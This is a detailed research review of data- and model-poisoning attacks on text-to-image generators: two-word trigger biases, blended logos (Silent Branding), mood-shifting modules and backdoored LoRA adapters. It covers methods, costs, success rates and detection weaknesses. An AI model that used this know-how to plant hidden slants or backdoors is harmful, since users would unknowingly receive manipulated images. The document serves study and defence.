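Naseh and colleagues describe several possible uses for a hidden slant. An advertiser could put Nike T-shirts on boys who are eating, a propagandist could make presidents resemble a particular politician, and someone else could make students look sad when they read. Most of the six slants they measured are harmless stand-ins for these uses, such as a top hat on Albert Einstein.

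### A trigger made of two words

Each trigger combines a noun with a verb or an adjective, such as "president" with "writing". Requiring two words makes the backdoor harder to find, because someone who tests the model one word at a time should see little sign of it. Naseh and colleagues believe they were the first to use composite triggers in generative models, though earlier work had used combinations of words to backdoor language models.

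The model has to learn to react to the two words together but not to either word alone, so the fine-tuning set contains three kinds of image-caption pair, with 400 of each.

| Trigger words in the caption | What the picture shows | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "President" and "writing" | A bald president in a red tie, writing | Links the attribute to the two words together |
| "President" only | An ordinary picture of a president | Keeps other presidents normal |
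| "Writing" only | An ordinary picture of someone writing | Keeps other writers normal |

The model can learn this distinction because the text encoder takes context into account. The vector for "writing" is different after "president" than after "poet", so the generator can link the red tie to the specific pair of words. The two vectors are still similar, which probably explains why the slant also leaks into prompts with only one of the words.

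The poisoned captions never mention the attribute, though every poisoned picture shows it. The trigger words "president" and "writing" are the only words that all the captions are sure to share, so training lowers the error by associating baldness and red ties with those two words together. If the captions said "a bald president in a red tie writing a speech", the words "bald" and "red tie" would already account for those details, as they do in many pictures from the model's original training, and the model would learn little connection between the details and the trigger words. Leaving the attribute out also makes the captions resemble the prompts that users will later type, which won't mention it either.

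An attacker would struggle to collect enough such pictures from the web. Naseh and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M for five of their word pairs. "Chinese" and "eating" occurred together in 1,873 captions, "president" and "writing" in 1,005, "doctor" and "reading" in 791, "Einstein" and "writing" in 88, and "professor" and "cinematic" in 7. Only one of the 1,005 pictures for "president" and "writing" showed a bald president in a red tie.

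Naseh and colleagues generated the pictures instead. They used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to write varied prompts that included the attribute, and Midjourney to make pictures from those prompts. They then removed the attribute from the captions. About 78 percent of the generated image-caption pairs passed LAION's CLIP threshold of 0.3, and the average score was 0.33.

### Six slants compared with clean models

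Naseh and colleagues tested all six attacks in the same way as "doctor" and "reading", generating 20 images for each of 300 prompts, or 6,000 images from each model. The prompts were split equally between short, medium and long.

| Trigger words | Planted attribute | Model | Bias rate, clean | Bias rate, poisoned | Increase in points | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "President", "writing" | Bald, with a red tie | SDXL | 12.0% | 64.6% | 52.6 | 5.4 |
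| "Chinese", "eating" | Old | SDXL | 43.9% | 68.8% | 24.9 | 1.6 |
| "Professor", "cinematic" | Female | SDXL | 8.6% | 68.5% | 59.9 | 8.0 |
| "President", "writing" | Yellow wall | Stable Diffusion 2 | 13.5% | 50.2% | 36.7 | 3.7 |
| "Doctor", "reading" | Dark skin | Stable Diffusion 2 | 18.2% | 80.8% | 62.6 | 4.4 |
| "Einstein", "writing" | Top hat | Stable Diffusion 2 | 6.9% | 47.4% | 40.5 | 6.9 |

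The last two columns are calculated from the two bias rates. According to the preprint's abstract, the biases increase four to eight times, but two of the six multiples, which go up to 8.0, are below four. The multiple for the yellow wall is just under four, and the one for the old Chinese person is only 1.6. However, a multiple is a poor measure when the clean rate is already high. Starting from 43.9 percent, even a perfect attack could have reached only 2.3 times the clean rate. The increase in percentage points is a fairer comparison, and the attack on age was the weakest by that measure too.

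Chance cannot explain these increases. Images from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the 6,000 images provide less information than 6,000 independent ones would. But even if we counted each prompt only once, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about four points at most.

The same rates may not hold for real users. GPT-4 wrote all the test prompts with both trigger words, as well as the training captions, so the test prompts may resemble the training data more closely than real ones would. Naseh and colleagues wanted to use real prompts from Midjourney and from DiffusionDB, a collection of 14 million generated images with their prompts, but found too few that contained both words.

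That scarcity also limits the harm an attacker can do, because few people will ask for a doctor who is reading and see the slanted pictures. A more common pair would reach more people, but they might notice a pattern, and ordinary training data would contain more pictures that contradict the poison. Even a rare pair would still appear in some prompts on a service with many millions of users.

The planted attributes appeared more often with simple prompts. When Naseh and colleagues generated 1,000 images from "a photo of a doctor reading a book", every one showed the planted attribute, as did every image of a Chinese person eating food. The rate was 88.6 percent for the bald president and 74.3 percent for Einstein's top hat, and it averaged about 94 percent across all the attacks. Each attack's rate comes from a single prompt, whereas the results in the table cover 300 prompts.

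LLaVA's labels seem good enough for these comparisons. It agreed with human raters on 97.6 percent of individual images for skin colour, and less often for top hats. The other four attributes had no such check, and "old" is especially vague. LLaVA also answered the question "Do you see a dark-skinned person?", so a picture of a light-skinned doctor with a dark-skinned patient could count as a success. Such errors would affect the clean model too, and are unlikely to account for an increase of 60 points.

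A stricter control would have been a copy of the model fine-tuned on the same number of harmless Midjourney pictures. Midjourney tends to depict doctors and professors in particular ways, so training on its pictures could change a model's proportions even without an attack. This effect is probably too small to explain a change from 18.2 to 80.8 percent, but it may explain some of the smaller changes.

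A higher bias rate does not always mean a less fair model. Clean SDXL drew women in 8.6 percent of its pictures of cinematic professors, so the poisoned model's 68.5 percent is closer to an even split. Naseh and colleagues note that the same method could correct a bias by adding more representative pictures of a profession. The poisoning is an attack because somebody secretly chose the change for people who will use the model.

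### When only one of the words appears

The one-word training pairs did not fully confine the slant to prompts with both words. Naseh and colleagues also measured the bias rate for each word separately.

| Planted attribute | First word alone, clean to poisoned | Second word alone, clean to poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Bald, with a red tie | "President": 8.5% to 18.6% | "Writing": 0.3% to 1.0% |
| Old | "Chinese": 32.1% to 42.6% | "Eating": 23.1% to 29.8% |
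| Female | "Professor": 14.7% to 59.7% | "Cinematic": 15.8% to 37.9% |
| Yellow wall | "President": 19.4% to 20.4% | "Writing": 20.4% to 22.9% |
| Dark skin | "Doctor": 16.6% to 33.9% | "Reading": 9.8% to 31.1% |
| Top hat | "Einstein": 7.8% to 13.4% | "Writing": 5.4% to 6.4% |

For "professor" and "cinematic", the average over the two words rose from 15.3 to 48.8 percent. "Professor" alone produced women in 59.7 percent of images, only about nine points less than the full trigger. This was close to a one-word backdoor, and anyone who compared the two models' pictures of professors would have found it. This is possibly because "cinematic" describes the style of an image and almost nothing about the person in it, so the text encoder may give "a cinematic professor" nearly the same vectors as "a professor".

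The yellow wall appeared almost only when the prompt contained both words. Naseh and colleagues leave the question of which kinds of word leak most to future work. The results don't suggest a simple rule, so an attacker would have to test each pair.

Adding more of the clean one-word pairs considerably reduced the leak. Naseh and colleagues also varied the number of poison samples from 50 to 1,600. More poison samples strengthened the slant for both kinds of prompt, though more slowly for prompts with one word. A stronger attack is therefore easier to notice unless the attacker also adds more clean pairs.

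When neither word was in the prompt, the poisoned models behaved almost normally, with bias rates at most two points above those of the clean models.

### More data and later training

The fine-tuning sets in the main tests were small, and a third of their pairs were poisoned. Naseh and colleagues also mixed the same 400 poison samples and 800 clean one-word pairs into larger sets of up to 200,000 pairs, where poison made up as little as 0.2 percent. They report that the bias rate in the largest set was still significantly higher than the clean model's, both for dark-skinned doctors and for Einstein's top hat.

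Very few clean captions contain both trigger words, so the result is less surprising than the small share makes it seem. "Doctor" and "reading" occur together in 791 of LAION-400M's roughly 413 million captions. If the added pairs resembled LAION-400M, 200,000 of them would include, on average, fewer than one picture of a doctor reading. The larger sets would contain more doctors and more people reading, but almost no pairs that directly contradicted the poisoned ones.

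Similarly, Souly and colleagues found that in language models, a backdoor with a rare trigger needed about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of how much clean text there was. A pair of common words can be nearly as rare as a strange character.

For the same reason, poisoning a model through web data is more plausible than it first appears. If an attacker got 400 poisoned pictures of reading doctors into LAION-400M, they would make up about a third of its pictures captioned with both words. The collection already has many captions with only one of the words, so the attacker might not need to supply clean pairs. However, training on hundreds of millions of pictures repeats each one far fewer times than fine-tuning on a small set does. The model also learns about reading doctors from pictures with related captions, such as nurses with charts. Naseh and colleagues did not train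 a model from scratch, so their results do not show whether 400 pictures would be enough.

Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on between 5,000 and 50,000 clean pairs. The bias rate fell as the number of pairs rose, but even after 50,000 it was higher than in a clean model. Some bias probably remained because, again, unrelated pictures hardly affect the association. A developer who knew the trigger could instead train on pictures of varied doctors reading, which should work much faster, as similar training did against BadT2I.

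### What the poison costs

Naseh and colleagues put the cost of an attack at 10 to 15 dollars in the USENIX version. The preprint gave 12 to 18 dollars, and its breakdown shows where the money goes. A Midjourney request cost two to three cents. Since about 80 percent of the pictures passed the CLIP filter, 400 usable samples took about 500 requests, or

$$500\times\$0.02=\$10\quad\text{to}\quad500\times\$0.03=\$15.$$

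Writing the prompts with GPT-4 added $2.80, for a total of $12.80 to $17.80. Each Midjourney request returns a grid of several pictures, so an attacker willing to repeat some captions could have used them all and cut the total to about $6.

These sums cover only the poison samples. Generating the 800 clean one-word pairs at the same price would roughly triple the cost of the pictures, although clean pictures are easy to find elsewhere. Fine-tuning a model and testing it for the slant also take computing time. All of this is still cheap for a company or a political campaign. Most attackers would find it much harder to get people to use the poisoned model, or to get the pictures into someone else's training set, than to pay for the pictures.

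Other researchers have since used the method to build test models with known biases. *AutoDebias* (2025), which proposes a way to remove biases from image generators, describes 17 poisoned Stable Diffusion models, with attributes that range from demographic traits to Nike T-shirts. It used FLUX instead of Midjourney to generate the pictures, so the attack does not depend on one commercial service.

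### How hard the slant is to notice

The preprint concludes that the biases "remain largely undetectable". Its evidence is that the CLIP similarity between prompts and images hardly changed. For prompts with both trigger words, the average score always stayed within 0.1 of the clean model's, and typical scores were around 20.

A stable score is weak evidence that people would not notice the slant. An attack that put every doctor in a top hat could also leave the score stable, because the prompt does not mention hats.

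The rest of the argument depends on Naseh and colleagues' assumption that users tend to overlook other details as long as the picture contains what they asked for. They did not test this with users. The assumption is plausible for a yellow wall, but less so for Einstein in a top hat, which many people would find odd the first time they saw it.

Naseh and colleagues also say that users are more likely to notice a slant when its rate approaches 100 percent, and that an attacker should therefore aim lower. But two of their own attacks reached 100 percent on the simple prompts that a casual user might type. Suppose that a user generates four pictures with varied prompts at the measured rate of 80.8 percent. If the pictures were independent, all four would show dark-skinned doctors with a probability of

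$$0.808^4\approx0.43.$$

In the clean model the probability would be about 0.001. Four similar pictures might still not arouse suspicion, because clean image generators are often just as uniform and users may see the similarity as a quirk of the model. At a rate of 8.6 percent women, a set of four cinematic professors from clean SDXL would include no women about 70 percent of the time.

Huang (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, classes skin colour and gender as explicit biases because they have recognisable visual patterns, and proposes a subtler kind that shows up differently from one picture to the next. The method calculates a general direction in the space of prompt encodings and shifts each prompt's encoding along it by an amount that depends on the prompt. It needs no retraining, but the attacker has to add a module to the model. By Huang's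 standard, the slants that Naseh and colleagues planted are fairly easy to see for anyone who looks for them.

A suspected slant is easy to measure. Someone who suspects the words "doctor" and "reading" could generate ten pictures and flag the model if six or more showed dark-skinned doctors. At the measured rates, and again treating the pictures as independent, this test would miss the poisoned model about 3 percent of the time and wrongly flag a clean one about 0.4 percent. It is harder to know which words and which attribute to test. The USENIX abstract makes this narrower claim, that biased images are hard to detect "without knowing that bias in advance", and the evidence supports it much better.

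Naseh and colleagues tried a test for a defender who knows the trigger but not the attribute. They gave each model 100 prompts with both trigger words and 100 with only the noun, then used a program to sort the resulting latent codes into two groups. For skin colour, the two kinds of prompt separated more clearly in the poisoned model, with figures of 28.1 and 70.2 percent for the two groups, than in the clean one, with 42.6 and 58.7. The figures for the top hat also differed between the models, but they are hard to interpret because they add up to about 71 percent for one model and 77 percent for the other, and the preprint does not explain why. At best, the test suggests that a defender who already knows the trigger can find a trace of the slant in the latent codes.

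### Would detailed captions weaken the attack?

The attack depends on captions that leave out the planted attribute. An attacker who fine-tunes and publishes a model controls the captions. An attacker who puts pictures on the web does not, because many developers now replace web captions with ones from a captioning model. The new caption might read "a bald man in a red tie writes at a desk", which restores the words that the attacker left out.

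Neither Naseh and colleagues' preprint nor Wu and colleagues' work on captioning models tests how much protection this gives, but the mechanism suggests that it should help. If the caption includes "red tie", the model can learn to associate the tie with those words and should be less likely to link it to presidents who write. The new caption may also lack a trigger word, for example if the captioning model describes a president only as a man in a suit.

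The protection would probably vary with the attribute. Even a short caption usually identifies a person as a man or a woman, so the female professor would be among the easiest slants to expose. Most captions would also mention something as conspicuous as a top hat. A detailed caption might describe a yellow wall, while a brief one would leave it out. Skin colour is the hardest case, because a developer may prefer captions that do not describe people by race. LLaVA recognised dark skin reliably when Naseh and colleagues asked about it, but a captioning model may omit an attribute it can recognise.

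Even a complete caption might not remove the slant entirely. A user's prompt is usually much shorter than a detailed caption, so the model still has to fill in what the prompt leaves out. If nearly all the training pictures of presidents writing show red ties, the model may draw a red tie for a short prompt even if every caption mentioned the tie. Training on a mixture of short and detailed captions would also leave some of the original omissions in place.

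An attacker could try to keep the attribute out of the new captions by altering the pictures. Wu and colleagues altered pictures to make captioning models name the wrong subject, so it may also be possible to make the models overlook a tie. But the poison would then lose one of its main advantages, which is that it contains no altered pictures for a filter to detect.

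## Silent Branding: logos that appear without a trigger

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) used no trigger words, whereas the biases inserted by Naseh and colleagues appear only when a prompt contains two particular words. They blended a logo into the images of a fine-tuning set and left the captions unchanged. Models trained on the set then drew the logo for prompts that mentioned neither the brand nor a logo.

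The attacker in the Silent Branding scenario is a company that wants exposure for a new logo. It adds the logo to a set of attractive pictures and uploads them to a site where people share training data, such as Hugging Face or Civitai. Someone downloads the set, fine-tunes an image generator on it and posts the results online. The company alters only the data, not the model or the training procedure, so this is data poisoning in the strict sense. It is also clean-label, because the captions still match the pictures, although they don't mention the logo.

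### Why repetition is enough

Jang and colleagues first fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that did not describe the toy. The toy then appeared in all the sample images, including one for the prompt "a cozy campfire scene". A similar problem occurs when people fine-tune a model on a few photographs of one subject and the model also learns a background that recurs in them.

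The training loss explains the effect. Let $b=1$ mean that a picture contains the logo, and suppose that a share $p$ of the training pictures contain it, regardless of their captions. Then for every caption $y$,

$$P(b=1\mid y)=p.$$

In Naseh and colleagues' training set, this probability was high only for captions with both trigger words, so the model linked the attribute to those words. Here no word predicts the logo better than any other. A model that learned the data perfectly would put the logo in a fraction $p$ of its images, whatever the prompt.

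The variety of the pictures helps the attack because their differences move the model's weights in many directions, while every altered picture moves them towards the same logo, much like Nightshade's consistent samples. As in Naseh and colleagues' attack, the captions must also omit the added detail, or the model would draw it mainly on request.

### Blending a logo into existing pictures

Logos pasted at random would teach the model to add something like a watermark to its pictures. Jang and colleagues therefore wrote a program that puts the logo where it could plausibly appear. It first trains a copy of SDXL to draw the logo. This copy then lightly edits each picture, and the program checks where a logo begins to emerge, usually on a surface that suits it. Finally, the program redraws only that spot in the style of the original picture and sharpens the logo's details so that another model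 can learn them. In a black-and-white photograph the logo comes out in black and white, and on one tarot card the NVIDIA logo became a crown.

The method had trouble with smooth scenes such as snowfields, where a logo either stood out or failed to appear. Jang and colleagues left out the failures and favoured detailed pictures. An attacker who assembles the whole dataset could do the same.

### How often the logo came back

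Jang and colleagues used two datasets. The first was 3,000 images from Midjourney-v6, a public collection of about 1.2 million generated images that people use to improve a model's general quality. The second was 78 tarot cards, used to teach a model one drawing style. They tested eight invented logos that no model could have seen before and six real ones that SDXL could not draw.

Silent Branding fine-tuned SDXL with a LoRA adapter and generated 100 images from new prompts. A detection program then compared anything that looked like a logo with reference pictures of the intended logo. The results are averages over the invented logos.

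| Share of altered pictures | Logo rate, Midjourney set | Logo rate, tarot set | Passes through the Midjourney set before the first logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% | 28 |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% | 19.5 |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% | 10.4 |

The logo rates come from models trained for 20 passes through the Midjourney set and 50 through the tarot set. The last column comes from a cruder test that used four images of a backpack after each pass, which is why the first logo at a 25 percent share seems to appear after the rate had already reached 10.5 percent. Shorter training would probably produce fewer logos.

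Every rate is well below the share of altered pictures. Training may have stopped too early for the model to match the data, and some prompts may leave no good place for a logo. The detection program also misses some heavily stylised logos and reports some that aren't there. People who were shown a picture of the logo found it in 85 percent of the images the program had flagged. Correcting for this would lower the 45 percent rate to about 38 percent, but nobody checked the unflagged images, so this figure leaves out any logos the program missed.

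Pan, Yao and colleagues had found the opposite pattern with a cruder attack in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023). They put a visible patch on pictures of other things and captioned them as garbage trucks. These pictures made up 10 percent of a training set with ten classes, so they were roughly half of all the pictures with that caption. When they asked the trained model for a garbage truck, 73.4 percent of the images had the patch.

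The difference may come from guidance, a standard step in image generation that exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures for the prompt from pictures in general. Guidance would exaggerate the patch, because it distinguished garbage trucks from other pictures, but not a logo that appears equally often with every caption. Pan and colleagues varied the strength of guidance, but only with a patch tied to one caption.

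Every tarot test prompt began with the phrase that calls up the card style, so the model may have linked the logo partly to that phrase, which would then act somewhat like a trigger. Anyone who wants tarot cards will type the phrase anyway, but the test doesn't show how often the logo would appear in other pictures.

The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a logo rate of 27.6 percent using the Midjourney set, and on FLUX, with 23.9 percent using the same set. Jang and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because the models differ in design and image size. The logo is an ordinary visible part of the picture, so the attacker doesn't have to tailor it to a particular model's encoder, a step Nightshade requires.

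A model trained on pictures from a poisoned model can also learn to produce the logo. Jang and colleagues trained second models on the output of four poisoned ones. The logo rates fell from 51, 48, 43 and 18 percent in the poisoned models to 43, 41, 35 and 7 percent in the second models. The drop would presumably be larger if the second models also trained on clean pictures.

### The price of doing without a trigger

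Jang and colleagues also tried versions of the attack with a trigger. In one, the captions of the altered pictures included "4K, high quality", a phrase many people add to their prompts. In another, only pictures of backpacks contained the logo. With 5 percent of the pictures altered, the logo rates were 45.5 and 48.5 percent. Without a trigger, a rate of 45 percent had required altering every picture.

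Silent Branding needs the logo in a large share of the whole training set because every clean picture weakens an attack that applies to all prompts, whereas a clean picture of a dog does little to weaken an attack on backpacks. A quarter of LAION-400M would be about 100 million pictures. Someone who gained control of 0.05 percent of that collection by buying expired domains and put a logo in every picture could expect it in only about one generated image in 2,000, even if the model reproduced the share exactly. Silent Branding is therefore a threat mainly to people who fine-tune models on small sets from strangers, because the attacker then supplies the whole set and can put the logo in as many pictures as needed.

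Without a trigger, the logo can reach everyone who uses the model, but anyone can find it by generating ordinary pictures. If each image independently had a 45 percent chance of containing the logo, four images would include at least one about 91 percent of the time. At 10.5 percent, 40 images would include at least two about 93 percent of the time. Two copies of the same unfamiliar logo in unrelated scenes are a strong clue that the model was poisoned. Nobody has to guess a pair of trigger words, as they would to find a hidden bias towards dark-skinned doctors. But detectors that search for suspicious prompts don't help, because the prompts are normal.

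The attacker can make the logo harder to find by altering fewer pictures, but then fewer people see it.

### Would the person who picks the data notice?

Jang and colleagues compared their altered pictures with the originals, and with versions that had a logo of similar size pasted in at random.

| Measure | Midjourney, pasted | Midjourney, blended | Tarot, pasted | Tarot, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
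| PSNR, pixel similarity (higher is closer) | 20.59 | 24.81 | 18.68 | 21.17 |
| LPIPS, visible difference (lower is closer) | 0.121 | 0.095 | 0.126 | 0.102 |
| CLIP similarity to the original picture | 0.935 | 0.970 | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| Change in CLIP similarity to the caption | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Blending beat pasting on every measure, though only narrowly on some. A change of 0.008 in CLIP similarity would push very few pictures below a filter's threshold. But these scores measure how much a picture has changed, and an altered picture only has to look believable to get past a curator who has never seen the original.

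A human study tested that more directly. Each participant acted as someone choosing training data and judged 25 altered pictures, all containing the same logo, and 25 originals, one at a time. Participants were told that some pictures might be the work of an attacker. Jang and colleagues report that participants rejected between 0.5 and 1.5 percent of the pictures as manipulated, with similar rates for altered pictures and originals. They easily spotted the pasted logos, however. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given the same questions, also rejected blended pictures about as often as originals.

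This is good evidence that people who check pictures one by one will miss the logo, even after a warning. It would be stronger if the paper said how many people took part. The study also asked about single pictures, but the attack is easier to detect across a set, where the same logo recurs. When Jang and colleagues showed GPT-4o several pictures together, it often detected the repetition, and once it had found the logo in one picture, it kept finding it in others. They give examples but no detection rate, and say that the method needs too much computation for large sets.

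A less demanding check might crop everything that resembles a logo and compare the crops with one another. A mark that recurs in hundreds of unrelated pictures should stand out. The attack's own detection program already does most of this, but it compares the crops with a known logo.

Existing filters that look for patterns across a whole dataset may not help much against Silent Branding. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao et al., 2026) ranks each image-text pair by six measures, such as how common a phrase in its text is and whether similar pictures have similar texts. Over 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poison and 5.4 percent of the clean data, but those attacks targeted models that match pictures with text or describe them, not image generators. Silent Branding adds no repeated text, and a picture with a logo blended in stays so close to the original in CLIP's space that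 it should keep nearly the same neighbours, so the measures would have little to detect.

Automatic captions that mention the logo should weaken this attack, as they should weaken Naseh and colleagues' attack. They might also expose it, because a phrase such as "a round red logo" would appear suspiciously often in the new captions.

### Would the user notice?

There is much less evidence that the logos go unnoticed by people who use the poisoned model. The model's output scored almost the same with and without poisoning. After training on the Midjourney set, the average CLIP similarity between prompts and images was 0.313 with the logos and 0.314 without. For the tarot set, a style similarity score fell from 0.880 to 0.872. Neither score measures whether a person would notice the logo, and the 85 percent agreement in the detection check suggests that people usually can when they know what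 to look for.

The human study of stealth covered only the training pictures and did not test whether ordinary users would notice anything odd in a series of generated ones. Jang and colleagues expect the logos to work as advertising through the mere-exposure effect, in which people tend to prefer things they have seen before, but they did not test whether the generated pictures have this effect. An unknown logo on a backpack may well pass as decoration in one picture, but an advertiser needs people to see it many times, and each repetition makes it easier to notice.

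*Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (Sun, Hon and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection and proposes an attack that delays the logo's appearance. The researchers fine-tuned an image generator to hide a nearly invisible logo in the plain background of its pictures. The logo becomes visible only if the user later edits the picture with another model. For instance, someone who asks the second model to add a car may get a Mercedes.

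The logo appeared in 32.2 percent of edited images on average. That figure would be lower for a typical user, because Sun and colleagues chose editing requests that suited each logo. In a preliminary test, they used a Mercedes logo that they had added directly to the pictures. It appeared in 45 percent of images when the request was for a car and 4 percent when it was for a bag. The attack depends on a special training procedure and on victims downloading the finished model, so it is model poisoning by the NIST definition, although its developers call it "poison-based". In 92.3 percent of cases, redrawing the background before editing prevented the logo from appearing.

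### Changing the mood of every picture

Huang's implicit bias injection also works without a trigger, but it changes the mood of a picture rather than adding a recognisable object. It makes pictures gloomier or more cheerful through facial expressions, posture, weather or the state of a street. The attacker poisons no training data and instead adds a module between the text encoder and the image generator, leaving the weights of both unchanged.

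To find the direction of a mood, Huang had ChatGPT-4 write 200 neutral prompts and a negative version of each, with added adjectives such as "untidy". The average difference between their encodings gives a single direction $\bar v$:

$$\bar v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\tau(x_i^{\text{neg}})-\tau(x_i)\big),\qquad \tilde\tau(y)=\tau(y)+a(y)\odot\bar v.$$

Here $N$ is 200, $x_i$ is a neutral prompt and $x_i^{\text{neg}}$ is its negative version. For a user's prompt $y$, the module calculates weights $a(y)$, multiplies each entry of $\bar v$ by its weight (written $\odot$), and adds the result to the normal encoding $\tau(y)$. Without the weights, the shift would ruin some pictures and barely change others.

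Huang tested the module for negative mood on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 1,000 captions about people, using LLaVA to compare each altered picture with the clean one for the same caption. LLaVA rated the altered picture more negative in 80.2 percent of cases and more positive in 12.8 percent. With a module for positive mood, it rated the altered picture more positive in 83.7 percent of cases. The negative module also worked on prompts about animals and landscapes, which were not used to train it.

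The baseline for these figures comes from a control test in which the pictures in each pair were identical. LLaVA still called 14.4 percent of pictures more negative, so this is an error rate and not a measure of how negative the clean model's pictures were. LLaVA made more errors with SDXL, calling the second of two identical pictures more positive 46.9 percent of the time. With the negative module, it rated 35.1 percent of SDXL's pictures of people as more negative and 33.4 percent as more positive. The slant is clear in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but much less so in SDXL's pictures of people.

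Huang showed 24 people pairs of pictures, one clean and one altered, and asked which was more likely to contain a planted bias. They chose the altered picture 35.8 percent of the time and the clean one 35.7 percent, and were unsure the rest of the time. When asked which picture looked more negative, they chose the altered one 67.3 percent of the time and the clean one 8.9 percent. People could see the change in mood but did not recognise it as tampering. Ordinary users would find tampering even harder to identify, since they have no clean picture for comparison.

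Two existing methods for removing bias hardly helped, with negative ratings of 78.2 and 79.6 percent after treatment. The module should be easier to find than its effects, at least for someone who can inspect a downloaded model and knows which parts it should have, but users of an online service can't do that. Huang points out that a provider could switch the module on only for some countries or internet addresses, so testers elsewhere would get clean pictures.

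## MasqLoRA: backdoors in small add-on files

Many people who run open image generators add parts to them on purpose, so an add-on may look less suspicious than an unfamiliar module inside a downloaded model. One popular add-on is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small file of extra weights that lets a model generate a new character, product or drawing style. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a method they call MasqLoRA to train adapters that work as advertised but also contain a backdoor.

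### Teaching a model from a handful of pictures

A general image generator can't draw a particular person's dog if it has never trained on pictures of that dog. Personalisation solves this by briefly fine-tuning the model on a few photographs of the dog, captioned with a made-up word and an ordinary noun, such as "V dog". The prompt "V dog on a beach" then produces that dog on a beach. The same approach can teach a model a style.

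Fine-tuning every weight would produce a new file as large as the model. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

$$W'=W+\alpha\,BA .$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $B$ is an $m$ by $r$ matrix and $A$ is an $r$ by $n$ matrix. The rank $r$ is typically between 4 and 16, according to Lyu and colleagues. The user chooses the strength $\alpha$, usually between 0 and 1, where 0 switches the adapter off.

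Consider a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the width of the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its matrix holds $768\times768=589{,}824$ weights. At rank 8, the adapter stores

$$8\times(768+768)=12{,}288$$

numbers for this layer, one forty-eighth as many. The drawback is that the correction can change the layer's output along only eight independent directions.

A harmless adapter that Lyu and colleagues trained for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had about 11 million weights, compared with 860 million in the model. At two bytes per weight, the adapter would take up about 22 megabytes. Users can also load several adapters at once, and the model then adds all their corrections to $W$.

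People share these files on sites such as Civitai, LibLib and Hugging Face. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a case study that counted 868,069 adapters trained on Civitai in a month. The most popular adapters reach hundreds of thousands of downloads or more. Users generally choose them by their preview pictures, descriptions and ratings, and have no practical way to inspect the weights.

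Adapters on Civitai come with one or more words that users type to generate the new subject or style. The site calls these "trigger words". They are public and harmless, so this report calls them "activation words" to avoid confusion with a backdoor's trigger.

### Six pictures with the wrong caption

*Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor by personalising a model with pictures that don't match their captions. If the captions say "V car" but the pictures show a particular dog, the model learns to draw that dog when a prompt contains "V car".

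They compared two established ways of personalising a model, both of which minimise the usual training loss. Textual Inversion adds a new token to the text encoder's dictionary and learns only that token's vector $v$, leaving the image generator's weights fixed. DreamBooth uses tokens already in the dictionary and retrains the image generator's noise-predicting network, leaving the text encoder fixed.

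A new token can be an ordinary phrase. For example, the attacker can add "beautiful car" to the dictionary as a single token with its own vector. The words "beautiful" and "car" keep their old vectors, so each still produces normal pictures by itself.

With four to six pictures of the target object, the new token produced the attacker's target in 99 to 100 percent of images for all ten combinations of trigger and target that Huang and colleagues tried. With existing tokens, the rate ranged from 44 to 100 percent. Each rate comes from 100 images generated from one short prompt, and a CLIP model classified each image as looking more like the object named in the trigger or the attacker's target.

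In another test, the training set always had six pictures, but only some of them showed the dog. The rest were ordinary pictures of the object named in the trigger.

| Dog pictures out of six | New token, "V car" | New token, "V fridge" | Existing tokens, "V car" | Existing tokens, "V fridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 75% | 49% | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 73% | 77% | 3% | 100% |
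| 5 | 98% | 99% | 15% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

Huang and colleagues say that even one picture can be enough, but two dog pictures in a set of six had almost no effect. A single picture might still work if no others contradicted it, and an attacker who assembles the training set has no reason to include any that do.

The two methods differed even more on prompts without the trigger. Models with a new token drew the requested object about as reliably as a clean model. When Huang and colleagues retrained the noise-predicting network instead, the ten resulting models drew a recognisable fridge in only 6 percent of images on average and a recognisable backpack in 9 percent. Even dogs, the most reliable category, were recognisable in only 43 percent, so anyone who used such a model would soon notice that it was broken.

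Huang and colleagues therefore prefer the new token. Its vector enters the prompt's encoding only when the user types the trigger, so training it doesn't change how the model handles other prompts. This fits Chen and Zhu's finding that a backdoor did very little damage when they trained only the vector of one new token. With existing tokens, the encoding of "V car" is very close to one for which the generator already draws a car. The generator now has to learn to draw a dog for "V car", and it ends up drawing sometimes a car and sometimes a dog.

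The new token is easier to find for someone who can inspect the model. Huang and colleagues argue that a defender would struggle to pick it out among tens of thousands of dictionary entries. But the dictionaries of widely used text encoders are public, so a defender who knew which encoder the attacker had started from could find the added entry with a simple comparison.

### An adapter with a hidden second function

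MasqLoRA works without a new dictionary entry. In Lyu and colleagues' main example, the adapter makes a model draw a certain sports car in response to "car" and a cat in response to "cool car".

Seventy percent of the image-caption pairs in the training set are examples of the adapter's advertised function, such as pictures of a Lamborghini captioned "car". The other 30 percent are dirty-label poison, such as pictures of cats captioned "cool car". The mismatch would be obvious to anyone who saw the data, but the attacker publishes only the adapter.

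Ordinary training on these pairs yielded an adapter that produced the target in only 5.4 percent of images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9 percent with SDXL. Lyu and colleagues call the problem "semantic conflict". The encodings of "car" and "cool car" are close together, so the clean and poisoned pairs push the same few adjustable weights in opposite directions. They argue that a low-rank correction tends to change the model smoothly, which makes it hard to learn very different pictures for such similar prompts.

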